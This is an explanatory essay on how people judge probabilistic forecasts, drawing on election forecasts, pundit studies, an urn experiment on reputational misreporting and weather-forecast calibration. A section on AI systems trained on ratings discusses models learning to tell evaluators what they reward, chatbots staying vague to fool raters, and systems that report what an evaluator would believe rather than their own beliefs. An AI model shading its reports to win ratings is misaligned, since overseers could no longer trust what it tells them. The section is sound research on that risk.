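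*Probabilistic Forecasting Can Mislead Voters About Certainty of Election Outcomes*, from the Annenberg School for Communication, describes much of the world asking after the election how pollsters could have been so wrong. Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020), in *Projecting Confidence*, offer a possible explanation for why so many people blamed the forecasters. People tend to think about likelihood in rough categories, so they read an 85 per cent chance as "she will probably win" and judge the forecast wrong when she loses. Judging forecasts this way is hit counting, and it gives the forecaster who put her chance at 71 per cent the same mark as the one who put it at 99 per cent. Gelman (2020), in *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout*, repeats a question he and the political scientist Julia Azari asked after the election: if people are going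 to misunderstand a 70 per cent forecast anyway, "why not just call it 98% and get more attention?"

The Brier score does distinguish between the forecasters. The table's last column compares each forecast with the possibility that the race was really even.

| Chance given to Trump | Brier score after Trump's win | Brier score if Clinton had won | How much likelier Trump's win was if the race was even |
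|---|---|---|---|
| 28.6 per cent (FiveThirtyEight) | 0.51 | 0.08 | 1.7 times |
| 15 per cent (New York Times) | 0.72 | 0.02 | 3.3 times |
| 1 per cent (the most confident) | 0.98 | 0.0001 | 50 times |

A 50 per cent forecast would have scored 0.25, better than all three, so the result counts against each of them, but very unequally. Trump's victory was 1.9 times as likely under FiveThirtyEight's forecast as under the New York Times's, which is too small a difference to choose between them. It was 29 times as likely under FiveThirtyEight's forecast as under a 1 per cent forecast, which is a good reason to distrust whoever made one. Waiting for more elections would not help much with the closer comparison, because telling a 70 per cent forecaster from an 80 per cent one takes about a hundred outcomes, or more than four centuries of presidential elections.

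A judge could learn more from how the forecasters treated polling error. In Gelman's example, a candidate has 52 per cent in the polls, with a standard error of 2 points, which on the usual bell curve gives an 84 per cent chance of winning the popular vote. From the same polls, a forecaster who thinks the standard error is 1 point will say 98 per cent, and one who thinks it is 4 points will say 69 per cent. Westwood and colleagues cite research in which the total error of polls was often about twice the sampling error that pollsters report. They say many forecasts in 2016 exceeded 90 per cent because forecasters did not allow for this larger error, or for the tendency of polls to miss in the same direction.

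Small margins in three states also decided the election. Clinton lost Pennsylvania by 0.7 per cent, Michigan by 0.2 and Wisconsin by 0.8. If she had won all three, she would have become president, and anyone judging forecasts only by who won would have counted the 99 per cent forecast as correct.

People with money at stake kept using such forecasts despite the criticism. On election night in 2018, FiveThirtyEight's live model briefly gave the Republicans a 60 per cent chance of winning the House of Representatives, because partial counts had biased its estimate. The Republicans' odds on the betting market PredictIt rose above 50 per cent, and US government bond yields also jumped briefly. Westwood and colleagues take this as a sign that forecasts kept their influence after 2016, though bond traders are not typical lay judges.

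### Reading an 87 per cent chance

Some of the anger in 2016 may have come from a more basic confusion between a candidate's chance of winning and her share of the vote. Westwood and colleagues tested for this confusion with 4,151 members of a Pew Research Center survey panel, who read about an invented Senate race. For the candidate they were meant to favour, some saw the projected vote share, some saw the chance of winning implied by the same polls, and some saw both. A small lead in votes means a large chance of winning, and at the top of the range, 55 per cent of the vote corresponded to an 87 per cent chance.

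People who saw the 55 per cent vote share expected the candidate to get 56.5 per cent. People who saw the 87 per cent chance of winning expected 64.6 per cent of the vote, which would be a landslide. Among respondents who saw only a chance of winning, 8.6 per cent gave a vote share within a point of that chance, apparently confusing the two. But when the researchers asked how likely the candidate was to win, people who had read 87 per cent answered 69.9 per cent on average.

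Silver objected that the experiment found people underconfident, which contradicted the paper's argument that probabilistic forecasts make people too sure of the result and so keep some from voting. Gelman replied that he saw no evidence of underconfidence. Each was right about one of the two questions, since respondents understated the chance of winning but overstated the margin. Gelman also describes experiments by Oleg Urminsky and Lucy Shen with similar results. In one, with 1,163 people, those who saw Clinton's chance of winning expected her to get 60.5 per cent of the vote, when the forecast was 52.6 per cent. Those who saw her forecast vote share underestimated her chance of winning.

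Lowering an 87 per cent forecast to 70 per cent is not necessarily a mistake. Westwood and colleagues point out that a reader who knows statistics well would also move such forecasts towards even odds, because most forecasters underestimate polling error. But 38 per cent of all respondents gave the same number for the vote share and the chance of winning, so confusion between the two probably explains part of the shift.

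When the favourite loses, these two misreadings should affect the forecaster's reputation in opposite ways. Someone who reads an 87 per cent chance of winning as 70 per cent has less reason to be surprised. Someone who takes it to mean 65 per cent of the vote will think the forecast missed by 15 points if the candidate narrowly loses, when the polls behind it missed by 5. The respondents never learned who won the invented race, so it is still unknown which effect is larger.

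### The right winner or the closer margin

Sports fans and pundits often predict a margin as well as a winner, and a forecast that names the wrong winner can still be closer on the margin. Suppose one pundit says that Smith will win an election by 9 points, another says that Jones will win by 1, and Smith wins by 3. The second pundit picked the wrong winner but missed the margin by only 4 points, compared with 6 for the first. Naborn and Bogard published fifteen studies of such cases in 2025. They gave this example to 164 people, who tended to prefer the pundit who had picked Smith.

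To explain this, Naborn and Bogard propose that people judge the winner and the margin separately and give more weight to whichever matters more in the situation. They tested this by having 443 people compare two fans' predictions for a game. One fan had predicted that the Wildcats would lead by 10, the other that the Bulldogs would lead by 3, and the Wildcats led by 2. For some participants these were predictions of the final score, and for others of the half-time score, when a lead does not yet win the game. The preference for the fan who had picked the Wildcats was weaker when the predictions were for half-time. Framing a forecast so that the winner matters less can therefore make people pay more attention to the size of the error.

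The preference persisted even when the result depended heavily on luck. In another study, participants read about an election between Winters and Lester. Two weeks beforehand, the weather forecast gave a 60 per cent chance of rain in an area full of Winters's supporters, many of whom would stay at home if it rained. One pundit predicted that Winters would win by 9 points and the other that Lester would win by 1. It stayed dry and Winters won by 2. Participants thought better of the pundit who had picked Winters, even though that prediction was 7 points out and the other only 3. Participants apparently weren't told whether either pundit had allowed for the rain. They might reasonably have supposed that the first pundit understood the race better, although the second may simply have allowed for the likely rain.

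Experts were less drawn to forecasters who picked the winner, and gave them no special credit for it. The lay participants may still have been reasonable. Voters have to live with whoever takes office, whatever the margin, and Naborn and Bogard accept that picking the winner may be a sensible standard for people who care only about who wins. Relaxing that standard at half-time, as some participants did, seems more like judgment than bias because they were adjusting it to the stakes.

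Naborn and Bogard reply that the part of a result people care about most may not be the best guide to a forecaster's skill. They simulated a tournament with professional forecasts of American football games. Forecasters who had picked the winner of one game were about 4 per cent less likely to pick the winner of the next than forecasters whose predicted margin had been closer to the actual one. The difference is small, but it means that even someone who only wants to know who will win should look at the margins when choosing a forecaster.

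Hit rates can mislead even people who know them exactly. In *How Helpful is a Coin Toss?*, Naborn and Perfecto (2022) offered 278 people a choice between the prediction of a model that was right 50 per cent of the time and that of a model that was right 30 per cent of the time, and 77.7 per cent chose the first. In a contest between two sides, the second is more useful, because betting against it will be right 70 per cent of the time, while the first is no better than a coin toss.

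### Exact hits and average error

A forecast of a margin or other quantity can also be exactly right, and people seem to value this more than statisticians do. Dietvorst (2025), in *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions*, reports sixteen studies of how people trade the chance of an exact hit against the risk of a large miss. He describes each person's preferences with a penalty function, *P*(*e*), which gives how bad an error of size *e* feels to them. The best forecast for that person minimizes the expected penalty, which is the sum over all possible errors of *P*(*e*) times the probability of that error.

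Dietvorst illustrates this with the penalty function *P*(*e*) = *e*^α, where *e* is the size of the error, and a random generator that produces whole numbers from 0 to 5, with high numbers more common. The mean is 3.2, the median is 4 and the mode, or most frequent number, is 5. If α is 2, the penalty is the squared error and the best forecast is the mean, 3.2, although the generator can never produce it. If α is 1, every unit of error adds the same amount to the penalty and the best forecast is the median, 4. If α is below 1, each further unit adds less than the one before, which Dietvorst calls diminishing sensitivity to error. The best forecast then stays at 4 until α falls to about 2/9, where it jumps to the mode, 5.

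About 250 people saw the same distribution presented as the number of spotted petals on each of 35 flowers, then predicted the number on the next flower. Sixty-eight per cent gave an answer within half a petal of 5, the mode. Confusion does not seem to be the reason, because in two later studies participants who scored higher on a short numeracy test were more likely to predict the mode. When Dietvorst asked people how happy they would be with errors of different sizes, their ratings fell by 2.3 points on a nine-point scale between a perfect prediction and an error of one petal, and by no more than 0.95 points at any later step.

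People also chose between statistical models in this way, even when it lowered their expected bonus. In one experiment they watched two models make nine predictions each, then picked one to determine their bonus, which fell as the squared error rose. One model was exactly right six times and missed by 3, 7 and 11 on the rest. The other was never exactly right but avoided such large misses, and would have earned them about six cents more on average. Eighty-seven per cent chose the first model. Its average miss was smaller than the second model's (2.3 against 3.2), so it was the worse choice only under a rule that penalises large errors as heavily as this bonus did.

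People favor exact predictions, but most evidently do more than count them. In another experiment, 92 per cent of people preferred a model that missed by 1 on all ten predictions to one that was exactly right twice but missed by 4 or 8 on the others.

Diminishing sensitivity to forecasting error can turn people against algorithms in areas where no one can predict well. Dietvorst and Bharti (2020) ran nine studies with 4,820 participants for *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*. Participants became more likely to rely on their own forecasts as tasks became less predictable and even the best possible algorithm was exactly right less often. Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* adds that this happened even when participants recognised that the algorithm was better on average. They thought their own forecasts had a better chance of being perfect, and that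 mattered more to them. This is separate from the aversion people develop after watching an algorithm make mistakes.

In one of Dietvorst's later experiments, the pattern of a statistical model's errors affected how many people chose to rely on it. Participants predicted the output of a "number machine" over 20 trials alongside the model, then chose whether their own prediction or the model's would set their bonus. Their own predictions were off by 1.8 on average and the model's by 1. When the model was always off by exactly 1, only 36 per cent chose it. When it was exactly right half the time and off by 2 the other half, 51 per cent chose it, although the expected bonus was the same in both cases.

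### From margins to probabilities

The pundits in Naborn and Bogard's research and the models in Dietvorst's made point forecasts, which are single numbers for a margin, a count or a time. The findings only partly apply to an AI system that gives a probability, such as a 70 per cent chance of something happening.

Over a series of events, judging forecasters by how many winners they picked can favour the one with the worse Brier score. A forecaster who gives each pick a 95 per cent chance in ten games and gets seven right has a Brier score of 0.27, while one who gives each pick 60 per cent and gets six right has a lower, and so better, score of 0.24. A judge who prizes winners will choose the overconfident forecaster because of the extra hit. This conflict can't arise over a single yes-or-no event, because a forecaster who put the actual outcome above 50 per cent always has a better Brier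 score than one who put it below. It can arise over a single event when forecasters predict the margin, since the closer forecast may have picked the wrong winner.

Diminishing sensitivity would have a stronger effect if people applied it to probabilities. Suppose an overseer gives each forecast a penalty of *e*^α, where *e* is the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0). With α at 2 this is the Brier score, and with α at 1 it is equivalent to the improper linear score. For an event with a true chance of 0.7, the stated probability with the lowest expected penalty is about 0.84 when α is 1.5, and it rises to 1, a false certainty, when α is 1 or below. An overseer with α at 0.5 would give forecaster A, who says 0.7, an average penalty of 0.63 and the overconfident forecaster B, who says 0.95, only 0.45.

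People may not think of a 70 per cent forecast as 0.3 away from the truth when the event happens. Gaertig and Simmons's participants more often chose an adviser who gave uncertain advice than one who gave certain advice. Dietvorst suspects that people may mind large errors more when they consider many predictions together, as an overseer with a full record could do.

*Framing effect in evaluation of others' predictions* provides more direct evidence of how people judge probabilities once the outcome is known. In its seven experiments on forecasts of yes-or-no events, people judged a forecast to be more accurate when its wording matched what happened, even if they had seen both wordings and agreed that they were logically equivalent. In 2016, "a 71 per cent chance that Clinton wins" and "a 29 per cent chance that Trump wins" were the same forecast, ignoring minor candidates. After Trump's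 victory, the second version would probably have seemed more accurate. Before the result, people may have preferred the first, since Bagchi and Ince found that people trust a forecaster more for naming the likelier outcome.

### When the less likely outcome occurs

Wording also affects how much credibility a forecaster loses when an improbable event happens. Jenkins, Harris and Lark (2019), in *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, had 291 people read a volcanologist's forecast that lava might flow 3.5 kilometres from an erupting volcano. The forecast described the chance as "unlikely", as a "20% likelihood", or as both, in either order. Participants rated the volcanologist's knowledge and trustworthiness, learned that the lava had gone that far, and rated both again.

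The volcanologist lost credibility with every wording, least when giving only the number and most when giving only the word. Putting the number in brackets after the word was also significantly worse than giving only the number. In later experiments, a range such as 10 to 30 per cent protected credibility as well as a single figure did. More numerate participants lowered their ratings slightly more than others, but the difference was not statistically significant.

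One possible reason is that "unlikely" can sound like "it won't happen". When psychologists show people a chart of past outcomes and ask them to complete a sentence such as "It is unlikely that the floodwater will extend __ km", people tend to choose a distance greater than any on the chart. An overseer who reads the word that way will conclude that the forecast was wrong if the event happens.

However, numbers do not always have this advantage. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, noticed that Jenkins and colleagues had tested only forecasts where the less likely outcome happened. In two experiments, with 258 and 601 people, a financial adviser described a large rise in a stock as likely or unlikely, or gave it a high or low chance (70% or 20% in the first experiment, 75% or 25% in the second). Participants then learned that they had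 acted on the forecast and were much richer or poorer as a result.

When advisers gave a stock a low chance of rising, those who used a number kept more credibility than those who said "unlikely" if the stock rose, and less if it didn't. For high chances, the wording made no difference. Collins and Mandel's explanation is that "unlikely" directs attention to the event not happening, so it sounds like advice not to buy. "A 20% chance" still presents the event as a possibility, so the adviser gets less credit when it doesn't happen and less blame when it does. *Maintaining credibility when communicating uncertainty* (Jenkins and Harris, 2018) gives a similar explanation.

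The outcome affected the adviser's credibility far more than the wording of the forecast did. Collins and Mandel measured credibility by combining ratings of the adviser's accuracy, the credit or blame the adviser deserved, and future trust. In the first experiment, credibility averaged 6.97 when the forecast pointed the right way and 3.92 when it pointed the wrong way. In the second, the averages were 5.50 and 2.61. Some of the difference is blame for lost money rather than a judgment of the adviser's skill, but participants made that judgment from a single forecast.

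In the second experiment, Collins and Mandel also found that credibility was related to how close the stated probability had been to the outcome, but the relationship disappeared once they accounted for how clearly the forecast had implied a recommendation and whether following it had turned out well. The numerical forecasts are a weak test of this because they were all either 25 or 75 per cent, so closeness did not vary among hits or among misses. The verbal forecasts are a better test because participants' own numerical readings of "likely" and "unlikely" varied widely, and closeness made no difference there either. Participants seem to have treated a probability as a recommendation and judged the adviser by whether the recommendation was good. Collins and Mandel therefore suggest that experts separate forecasts from advice, using numbers for the former and reasoned arguments for the latter.

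## An urn experiment on forecasters who are judged by results

Collins and Mandel's participants thought much less of a financial adviser after a single bad result. Forecasters who know that clients judge them this way may change a forecast before giving it. *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) models when they will do so. In the model, an expert who wants only to seem well informed has private information about an event and sends a report to an evaluator. The evaluator later sees what happened and uses the report and the outcome to judge how good the expert's information was.

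Ottaviani and Sørensen show that such an expert generally has a reason not to be honest, even if the evaluator reasons perfectly. Their companion paper, *The strategy of professional forecasting* (2006), applies the model to numerical forecasts. Suppose everyone expects economic growth of about 2 per cent, but a forecaster's own research points to 6. If the research deserves as much weight as the general expectation, the honest forecast is 4 per cent. A client who knows how honest forecasters weigh their evidence can work back from the 4 to the 6. But the forecaster expects growth of about 4, and if that is right, the research will look 2 points out. The forecaster therefore says 3, which is what an honest forecaster would say if their research had pointed to 4, so that the client will think the research was more accurate.

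In general, if everyone expects a value of μ and the forecaster's research suggests *s*, which deserves a weight *w* between 0 and 1, the honest forecast is μ + *w*(*s* − μ). The forecaster is tempted to report μ + *w*²(*s* − μ) instead, which is closer to μ.

Clients who understand this temptation will allow for it, but that does not make forecasters honest, because they would start shading their forecasts again as soon as clients took them at their word. The two sides can settle only on vaguer reports, such as whether growth will be above or below 2 per cent. These reports don't mislead clients, but they tell them less than the forecaster knows, and forecasters' reputations are on average no better than before.

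The problem arises because the evaluator is judging expertise. If the evaluator instead commits in advance to scoring forecasts by their distance from the outcome, forecasters do best by reporting honestly. Other ways of judging push forecasters in the opposite direction. In a contest where many forecasters compete and only the closest wins, forecasters benefit from standing apart from the crowd, and the one in the example would say about 4.5. Experts who already know they are good may also exaggerate, because well-informed people hold extreme views more often. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite studies of real forecasters whose errors fit the contest model better than the reputation model.

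### Two urns

Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2022), in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, tested a simple version of the reputation model at Bocconi University in Milan. Half of the 94 participants were reporters and half were evaluators. In each round a computer drew a ball from one of two equally likely urns, each holding ten balls. Each ball had a core inside an opaque shell, and both core and shell could be either blue or orange. In the informative urn every shell matched its core. In the uninformative urn only half of the cores of each colour had a matching shell, so the shell's colour did not help predict the core's.

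The reporter saw the ball's shell, but not which urn it came from, and told the evaluator the shell's colour. The evaluator then saw the core and judged how likely the ball was to have come from the informative urn. The core stands for the event, the shell for the forecaster's evidence and the urn for the forecaster's expertise. Reporters earned one euro cent for each percentage point of the evaluator's assessment. Evaluators did best by stating what they believed.

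Blue cores were always more common. Reporters had to describe a blue shell truthfully but could call an orange shell blue. They chose whether to do so before they saw the shell.

Whether honesty benefits a forecaster depends on the mix of cores in the urns. Suppose each urn has six blue cores and four orange ones. The informative urn has four orange shells, all with orange cores. The uninformative urn has five orange shells, two with orange cores and three with blue. All 20 balls are equally likely to be drawn, and six of the nine orange shells contain an orange core, so the chance of an orange core inside an orange shell is 2/3. If each urn instead has eight blue cores and two orange ones, the informative urn has only two orange shells, both with orange cores. The uninformative urn still has five orange shells, but only one has an orange core. Three of the seven orange shells then contain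 an orange core, so the chance falls to 3/7.

Now suppose the evaluator trusts the report. Shell and core always match in the informative urn and match half the time in the other, so a match puts the chance that the urn is the informative one at 1/(1 + ½), or 2/3. A mismatch never happens in the informative urn, so it reduces the chance to zero. A reporter earns 67 cents for naming the core's colour and nothing otherwise, so the reporter should name the more likely colour.

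| After seeing an orange shell | 6 in 10 cores blue | 8 in 10 cores blue |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an orange core | 2/3 | 3/7 |
| Average earnings from reporting orange | 44 cents | 29 cents |
| Average earnings from reporting blue | 22 cents | 38 cents |

Forecasters no longer benefit from honesty once more than three quarters of the cores are blue, because even a core with an orange shell is then more likely to be blue.

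Even with 6 in 10 blue cores, honesty pays better only if the evaluator thinks that more than 4/7 of reporters are honest. An evaluator who thinks that reporters always say "blue" learns nothing from a blue report and leaves the chance at 50 per cent, whatever the core turns out to be. Reporting blue then earns 50 cents and reporting orange an average of 44, so reporters have a reason to always say "blue". With 8 in 10 blue cores, saying "blue" pays better whatever the evaluator believes about reporters, provided the evaluator reasons correctly from that belief.

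An overseer who counted hits would face a similar problem, favouring the honest reporter in the first setting and an uninformative one who always says "blue" in the second. Honest reports match the core 75 per cent of the time in both settings, while always saying "blue" is right 60 per cent of the time in the first and 80 per cent in the second.

### How often reporters were honest

Each participant played 64 rounds, half in each setting. In the later rounds, when they had experience of both, reporters chose to be honest 49 per cent of the time when 6 in 10 cores were blue and 37 per cent of the time when 8 in 10 were. The difference was statistically significant and in the direction the theory predicts, but the journal abstract of *Looking into Crystal Balls* calls misreporting "pervasive" even where honesty could have been an equilibrium.

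The averages hide differences between reporters. About 41 per cent misreported most of the time in both settings, and 30 per cent were mostly honest in both, perhaps because they disliked lying. Only 15 per cent switched between honesty and misreporting in the way the theory predicts if evaluators trust them.

Reporters had little reason to be honest in the first setting. Given the assessments evaluators made, reporters who saw an orange shell earned only about 2 cents more by being honest than by misreporting. When 8 in 10 cores were blue, misreporting earned them about 10 cents more.

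Meloso and colleagues also had new groups of reporters play against computerised evaluators. One program always treated the report as honest and calculated the chances correctly. With this program, honesty rose to about 66 per cent with 6 in 10 blue cores, but was about 34 per cent with 8 in 10, not significantly different from the rate with human evaluators. A second program started with no assumption about reporters' honesty and learned from experience. Reporters treated it much as they treated people, and were honest about 47 per cent of the time with 6 in 10 blue cores and 37 per cent with 8 in 10.

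A trusting evaluator can therefore make reporters more honest, but only when the honest report is also the one more likely to turn out right. The size of the reward may explain part of the effect, since honesty was worth 22 cents more than misreporting with the trusting program and only 2 cents more with people. Even with the trusting program, reporters chose to misreport about a third of the time.

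### How evaluators reacted to accuracy

The more often reporters call orange shells blue, the less an evaluator can learn from whether a blue report was right. Reporters misreported more when 8 in 10 cores were blue, so evaluators should have reacted less to accuracy in that setting, but they reacted more. The table compares their average assessments after a blue report with those of an ideal evaluator who knew how often reporters were honest.

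| Setting and result | Human evaluators | Ideal evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 in 10 blue, report right | 54 per cent | 57 per cent |
| 6 in 10 blue, report wrong | 35 per cent | 40 per cent |
| 8 in 10 blue, report right | 56 per cent | 55 per cent |
| 8 in 10 blue, report wrong | 30 per cent | 44 per cent |

When 8 in 10 cores were blue, human assessments were 26 points higher after a right answer than after a wrong one, though a gap of 11 points would have been justified. Most of the error came from judging reports too harshly when they turned out wrong.

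Evaluators seem to have mistaken accuracy for honesty. Blue reports are right more often when more cores are blue, even if every reporter lies about orange shells. When Meloso and colleagues simulated evaluators who took each accurate report as proof of honesty and each inaccurate one as proof of misreporting, the simulated evaluators made the same error. Orange reports did not require people to guess whether the reporter was honest, and the error came mainly from people who handled those reports correctly, so poor arithmetic does not explain it.

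The mistake made lying less profitable. With 8 in 10 blue cores, misreporting would have paid about 22 cents more than honesty under the ideal evaluator's assessments, compared with 10 cents more under the human assessments. A little under half of that reduction came from how evaluators treated blue reports, and the rest from how they treated orange ones. The orange part arose mainly because, after an orange report that proved wrong, evaluators put the chance that the urn was informative at 17 per cent on average, although such a report shows for certain that it was uninformative.

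### Colours and probabilities

In Bocconi University's *Why pundits can be unreliable*, Nunnari recommends that evaluators link their ratings to the accuracy of an expert's statements. This would not be enough when 8 in 10 cores are blue and only two reports are possible. After an orange shell, the core is still blue four times in seven, so a reporter paid only for naming the core's colour correctly would say "blue" whichever shell they had seen.

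Asking for a probability would help. In that setting, the chance of a blue core is 57 per cent after an orange shell and 92 per cent after a blue one. A reporter paid by the Brier score would do best to state the number that applied, which would reveal the shell. But the evaluator would also have to rely only on the score. An evaluator who used the numbers to judge expertise would recognise 57 per cent as a sign of an orange shell, and the reporter would again be tempted to say 92.

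The experiment did not test this, because reporters never stated a probability, so it gives no direct evidence about calibration, unlike the records of commercial weather forecasters who shade their rain probabilities. Overconfidence means, for example, saying 92 per cent when the evidence supports 57. A pull towards the expected answer can instead cause underconfidence, as when a forecaster has good grounds for 95 per cent but shades it towards an expected 60.

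### AI systems trained on ratings

The basic incentive can affect an AI system that does not know it is being evaluated. Suppose a system plays the reporter when 8 in 10 cores are blue, and training reinforces whatever earns higher ratings. After an orange shell, the human evaluators gave blue reports an average assessment of 45 per cent and orange reports 35 per cent. Training would therefore push the system towards saying "blue", much as training on human ratings pushes a language model towards answers that raters prefer.

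The incentive to say "blue" is stronger if evaluators never learn the core's colour. If they trusted the report, they could judge only by the shell colour it gave. When 6 in 10 cores are blue, six of the 11 blue shells are in the informative urn, but only four of the nine orange ones are. Evaluators would therefore put the chance that the ball came from the informative urn at 55 per cent after a blue report and 44 per cent after an orange one. Forecasters would then do better by saying "blue", even in the setting where honesty worked better before.

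In *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, Hörner and Onuchic (2026) study how raters could counteract this pull when they compare two chatbots. In their model, one chatbot knows the answer, a point on a scale, and the other is guessing. The rater has a rough idea of the truth and wants to pick the informed chatbot. If the rater picks at random whenever both answers are plausible, the guessing chatbot does best by staying near the middle of the scale, where the rater's information is less likely to contradict it. If the rater leans towards the more extreme answer in such cases, the informed chatbot does best by telling the truth and the other gains nothing from staying near the middle. Leaning this way doesn't reduce the rater's chance of picking the informed chatbot, because the two are equally likely to be the informed one. "Extreme" here means far from the middle of the scale, so the result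 does not justify preferring a 95 per cent forecast to a 70 per cent one. The result is also theoretical, and real raters may not choose this way.

Other parts of the theory require a system that models its evaluator. The growth forecaster who says 3 has worked out what the client will infer from each possible forecast. A system that has only learned which answers one group of raters rewarded cannot do this for a new user with different expectations without working out what that user expects.

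Training may produce such a system even if the raters never make a mistake. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) consider an AI system that answers questions about things its developers cannot observe. An honest system reports what it believes, while another might report whatever its evaluator would judge to be true. If the evaluator is always right during training, the two systems can give the same answers and earn the same rewards. They differ only later, on questions the evaluator would get wrong. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training method based only on feedback about a system's behaviour can guarantee an honest system. The proof does not show how often training would produce one that reports what its evaluator would believe.

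## Rain probabilities and public trust in weather forecasts

Unlike the reporters in the urn experiment, weather forecasters state probabilities. Americans have heard numerical chances of rain in the mass media since 1965, and everyone learns the outcome within days. Researchers have compared millions of these forecasts with what happened, so they can see how forecasters who depend on the public's good opinion choose their probabilities, and how the public responds.

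### What the stated chances of rain meant

The Weather Channel, a cable network with a popular website, is the best-studied commercial forecaster. In *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, Bickel and Kim (2008) collected about 169,000 probabilities from its online forecasts for 42 places in the United States, from November 2004 to January 2006. The forecasts covered the same day and each of the next nine, and Bickel and Kim checked them against hourly records from nearby weather stations. Rain or snow fell on about 21 per cent of the occasions.

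The channel's same-day forecasts from 40 to 90 per cent were well calibrated, but those below 40 per cent were too high. When the channel gave a 20 per cent chance of rain, it rained only 5.5 per cent of the time. Forecasters call this a wet bias. *Tut tut tut looks like rain* (Sharp, 2012) quotes a passage from Nate Silver's book that describes the bias as common among commercial forecasters and perhaps the "worst-kept secret in the business".

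The channel also avoided 50 per cent. It gave a 60 per cent chance of rain in 4,082 of its 16,815 forecasts for eight days ahead, and a 50 per cent chance in only 95. Silver writes that for many years it rounded 50 up to 60 or down to 40, because an even chance might seem "wishy-washy". Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, confirm that the gap was deliberate. The channel believed people would take 50 per cent to mean the forecaster did not know. But where it rains about one day in five, a 50 per cent forecast is a strong statement, because it is more than double the usual chance.

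This second study was much larger, covering 12.8 million forecasts for 734 weather stations between November 2008 and October 2010. It compared The Weather Channel with the government's National Weather Service and CustomWeather, a company that supplies forecasts to other businesses. The table shows some of its results alongside those of the earlier study and a smaller one in Oklahoma City.

| Forecaster | Stated chance of rain | How often it rained |
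|---|---|---|
| The Weather Channel, same day, 2004–06 | 20 per cent | 5.5 per cent |
| The Weather Channel, nine days ahead, 2004–06 | 60 per cent | 32 per cent at most |
| The Weather Channel, 2008–10 | 70 per cent | 84 per cent |
| Two Oklahoma City media forecasters, 1994–95 | 0 per cent | about 12 per cent |

Only some of these errors are overconfidence. A forecaster who says 20 per cent when the evidence supports 5.5, or 70 when it supports 84, is underconfident, because the stated probability is closer to 50 per cent than it should be. Each of these errors adds about 0.02 to the forecast's Brier score. Rounding 50 up to 60 is overconfident, but it adds only 0.01.

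The long-range forecasts were worse. Whatever probability the channel gave nine days ahead, it rained 12 to 32 per cent of the time. A forecast of 60 per cent was therefore at least 28 points too high, which added at least 0.08 to the Brier score. Bickel and Kim found that, for eight or nine days ahead, people would have done better to ignore the forecast and assume the average chance of rain. These forecasts came from computer guidance that the channel's meteorologists rarely edited.

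### Why forecasters might shade their numbers

The usual explanation for the wet bias is that people blame forecasters more for missed rain than for false alarms. Olson (2014), in *Accuracy of three major weather forecasting services*, argues that people notice when unexpected rain ruins a barbecue, but count themselves lucky when predicted rain doesn't fall. A forecaster who wants to be liked should therefore predict too much rain.

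The simplest version of this explanation does not fit The Weather Channel's record. If viewers dislike a given squared error several times more when it rains than when it stays dry, the forecaster does best by multiplying the true odds of rain by that same factor. Raising 5.5 per cent to 20 per cent requires multiplying the odds by about 4.3, which would also raise 50 per cent to 81 per cent. But the channel's same-day forecasts in the middle of the range were accurate. For the explanation to hold, viewers would have to resent rain mainly after forecasts they had taken as a promise of dry weather. That is plausible, and it would lead the forecaster to raise the low probabilities and leave the others unchanged.

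Bickel and Kim suggest a more mundane cause. The channel's meteorologists edited a verbal description of the forecast rather than the probabilities themselves, changing "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", for instance. A program then made the smallest change to the probabilities that would match the new description. It counted any chance of rain up to 29 per cent as dry, and seems to have treated all dry forecasts as nearly equivalent. If so, a 5 per cent chance could become 20 per cent without anyone intending to please viewers.

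The later study gives another reason to doubt that public resentment leads every forecaster to overstate the chance of rain. On average, over all the days ahead that each provider covered, all three understated it. The Weather Channel's forecasts averaged 21 per cent, while rain fell about 22 per cent of the time. CustomWeather, which forecast for whole days instead of twelve-hour periods, averaged 29 per cent against an actual frequency of 32. The National Weather Service averaged 18 per cent against 22, partly because it did not display chances of zero and seldom displayed 10 per cent, so Bickel and colleagues had to count a blank as zero. The Weather Channel still overstated the chance of rain for the next day in the cooler half of the year, forecasting 25 per cent on average against a frequency of 22.

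*Verification of Public Weather Forecasts Available Via the Media* (Brooks, Witt and Eilts, 1997) found the opposite of a wet bias in Oklahoma City. Local television should show a wet bias most clearly, since stations compete for viewers and Olson's comparison of three kinds of forecaster ranks local television last. The study recorded forecasts from three television stations, a newspaper and the National Weather Service for 14 months. Only two of the media forecasters gave numerical chances of rain, while the others used pictures of clouds or verbal descriptions. Both underestimated the chance of rain, mostly because they forecast 0 per cent too often. When one of them forecast seven days ahead, it rained after 20 per cent of its "0 per cent" forecasts and 19 per cent of its "20 per cent" forecasts.

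Forecasters who say 0 per cent when the chance is 12 per cent are overconfident, and viewers may have indirectly encouraged this by wanting forecasts for days that nobody could forecast well. Next TV's *Is Your Weatherman Off the Mark?* describes a Boston station that cut its forecast from five days to four. Its chief meteorologist was more confident about the shorter forecast, but viewers called to complain and the station soon restored the fifth day. In Oklahoma City, the two rain forecasts were at most 5 per cent better than the seasonal average by the third or fourth day, and worse by the seventh.

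The channel's avoidance of 50 per cent is the best-documented case of a forecaster changing a probability to suit its audience, because the reason is on record. But the channel was acting on a belief about its viewers that may have been wrong.

### What people think a 30 per cent chance means

People can judge whether a probability was right only if they know what it refers to. In autumn 2002, Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues asked 750 people in public places in five cities what "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" means (*A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, 2005). They offered three answers: it will rain tomorrow in 30 per cent of the region, it will rain tomorrow for 30 per cent of the time, or it will rain on 30 per cent of days like tomorrow. Meteorologists mean the third.

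About two thirds of New Yorkers chose the meteorologists' meaning. Between a fifth and a third of people in Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens did, and the most popular answer there was that it would rain for 30 per cent of the time. Many Europeans rated the correct answer the least appropriate of the three, and one person in Milan called the idea of a percentage of days "most absurd". Others suggested different meanings, such as that three in ten meteorologists expected rain. A young woman in Athens came close to the right idea when she said, "If we had 100 lives, it would rain in 30 of these tomorrow."

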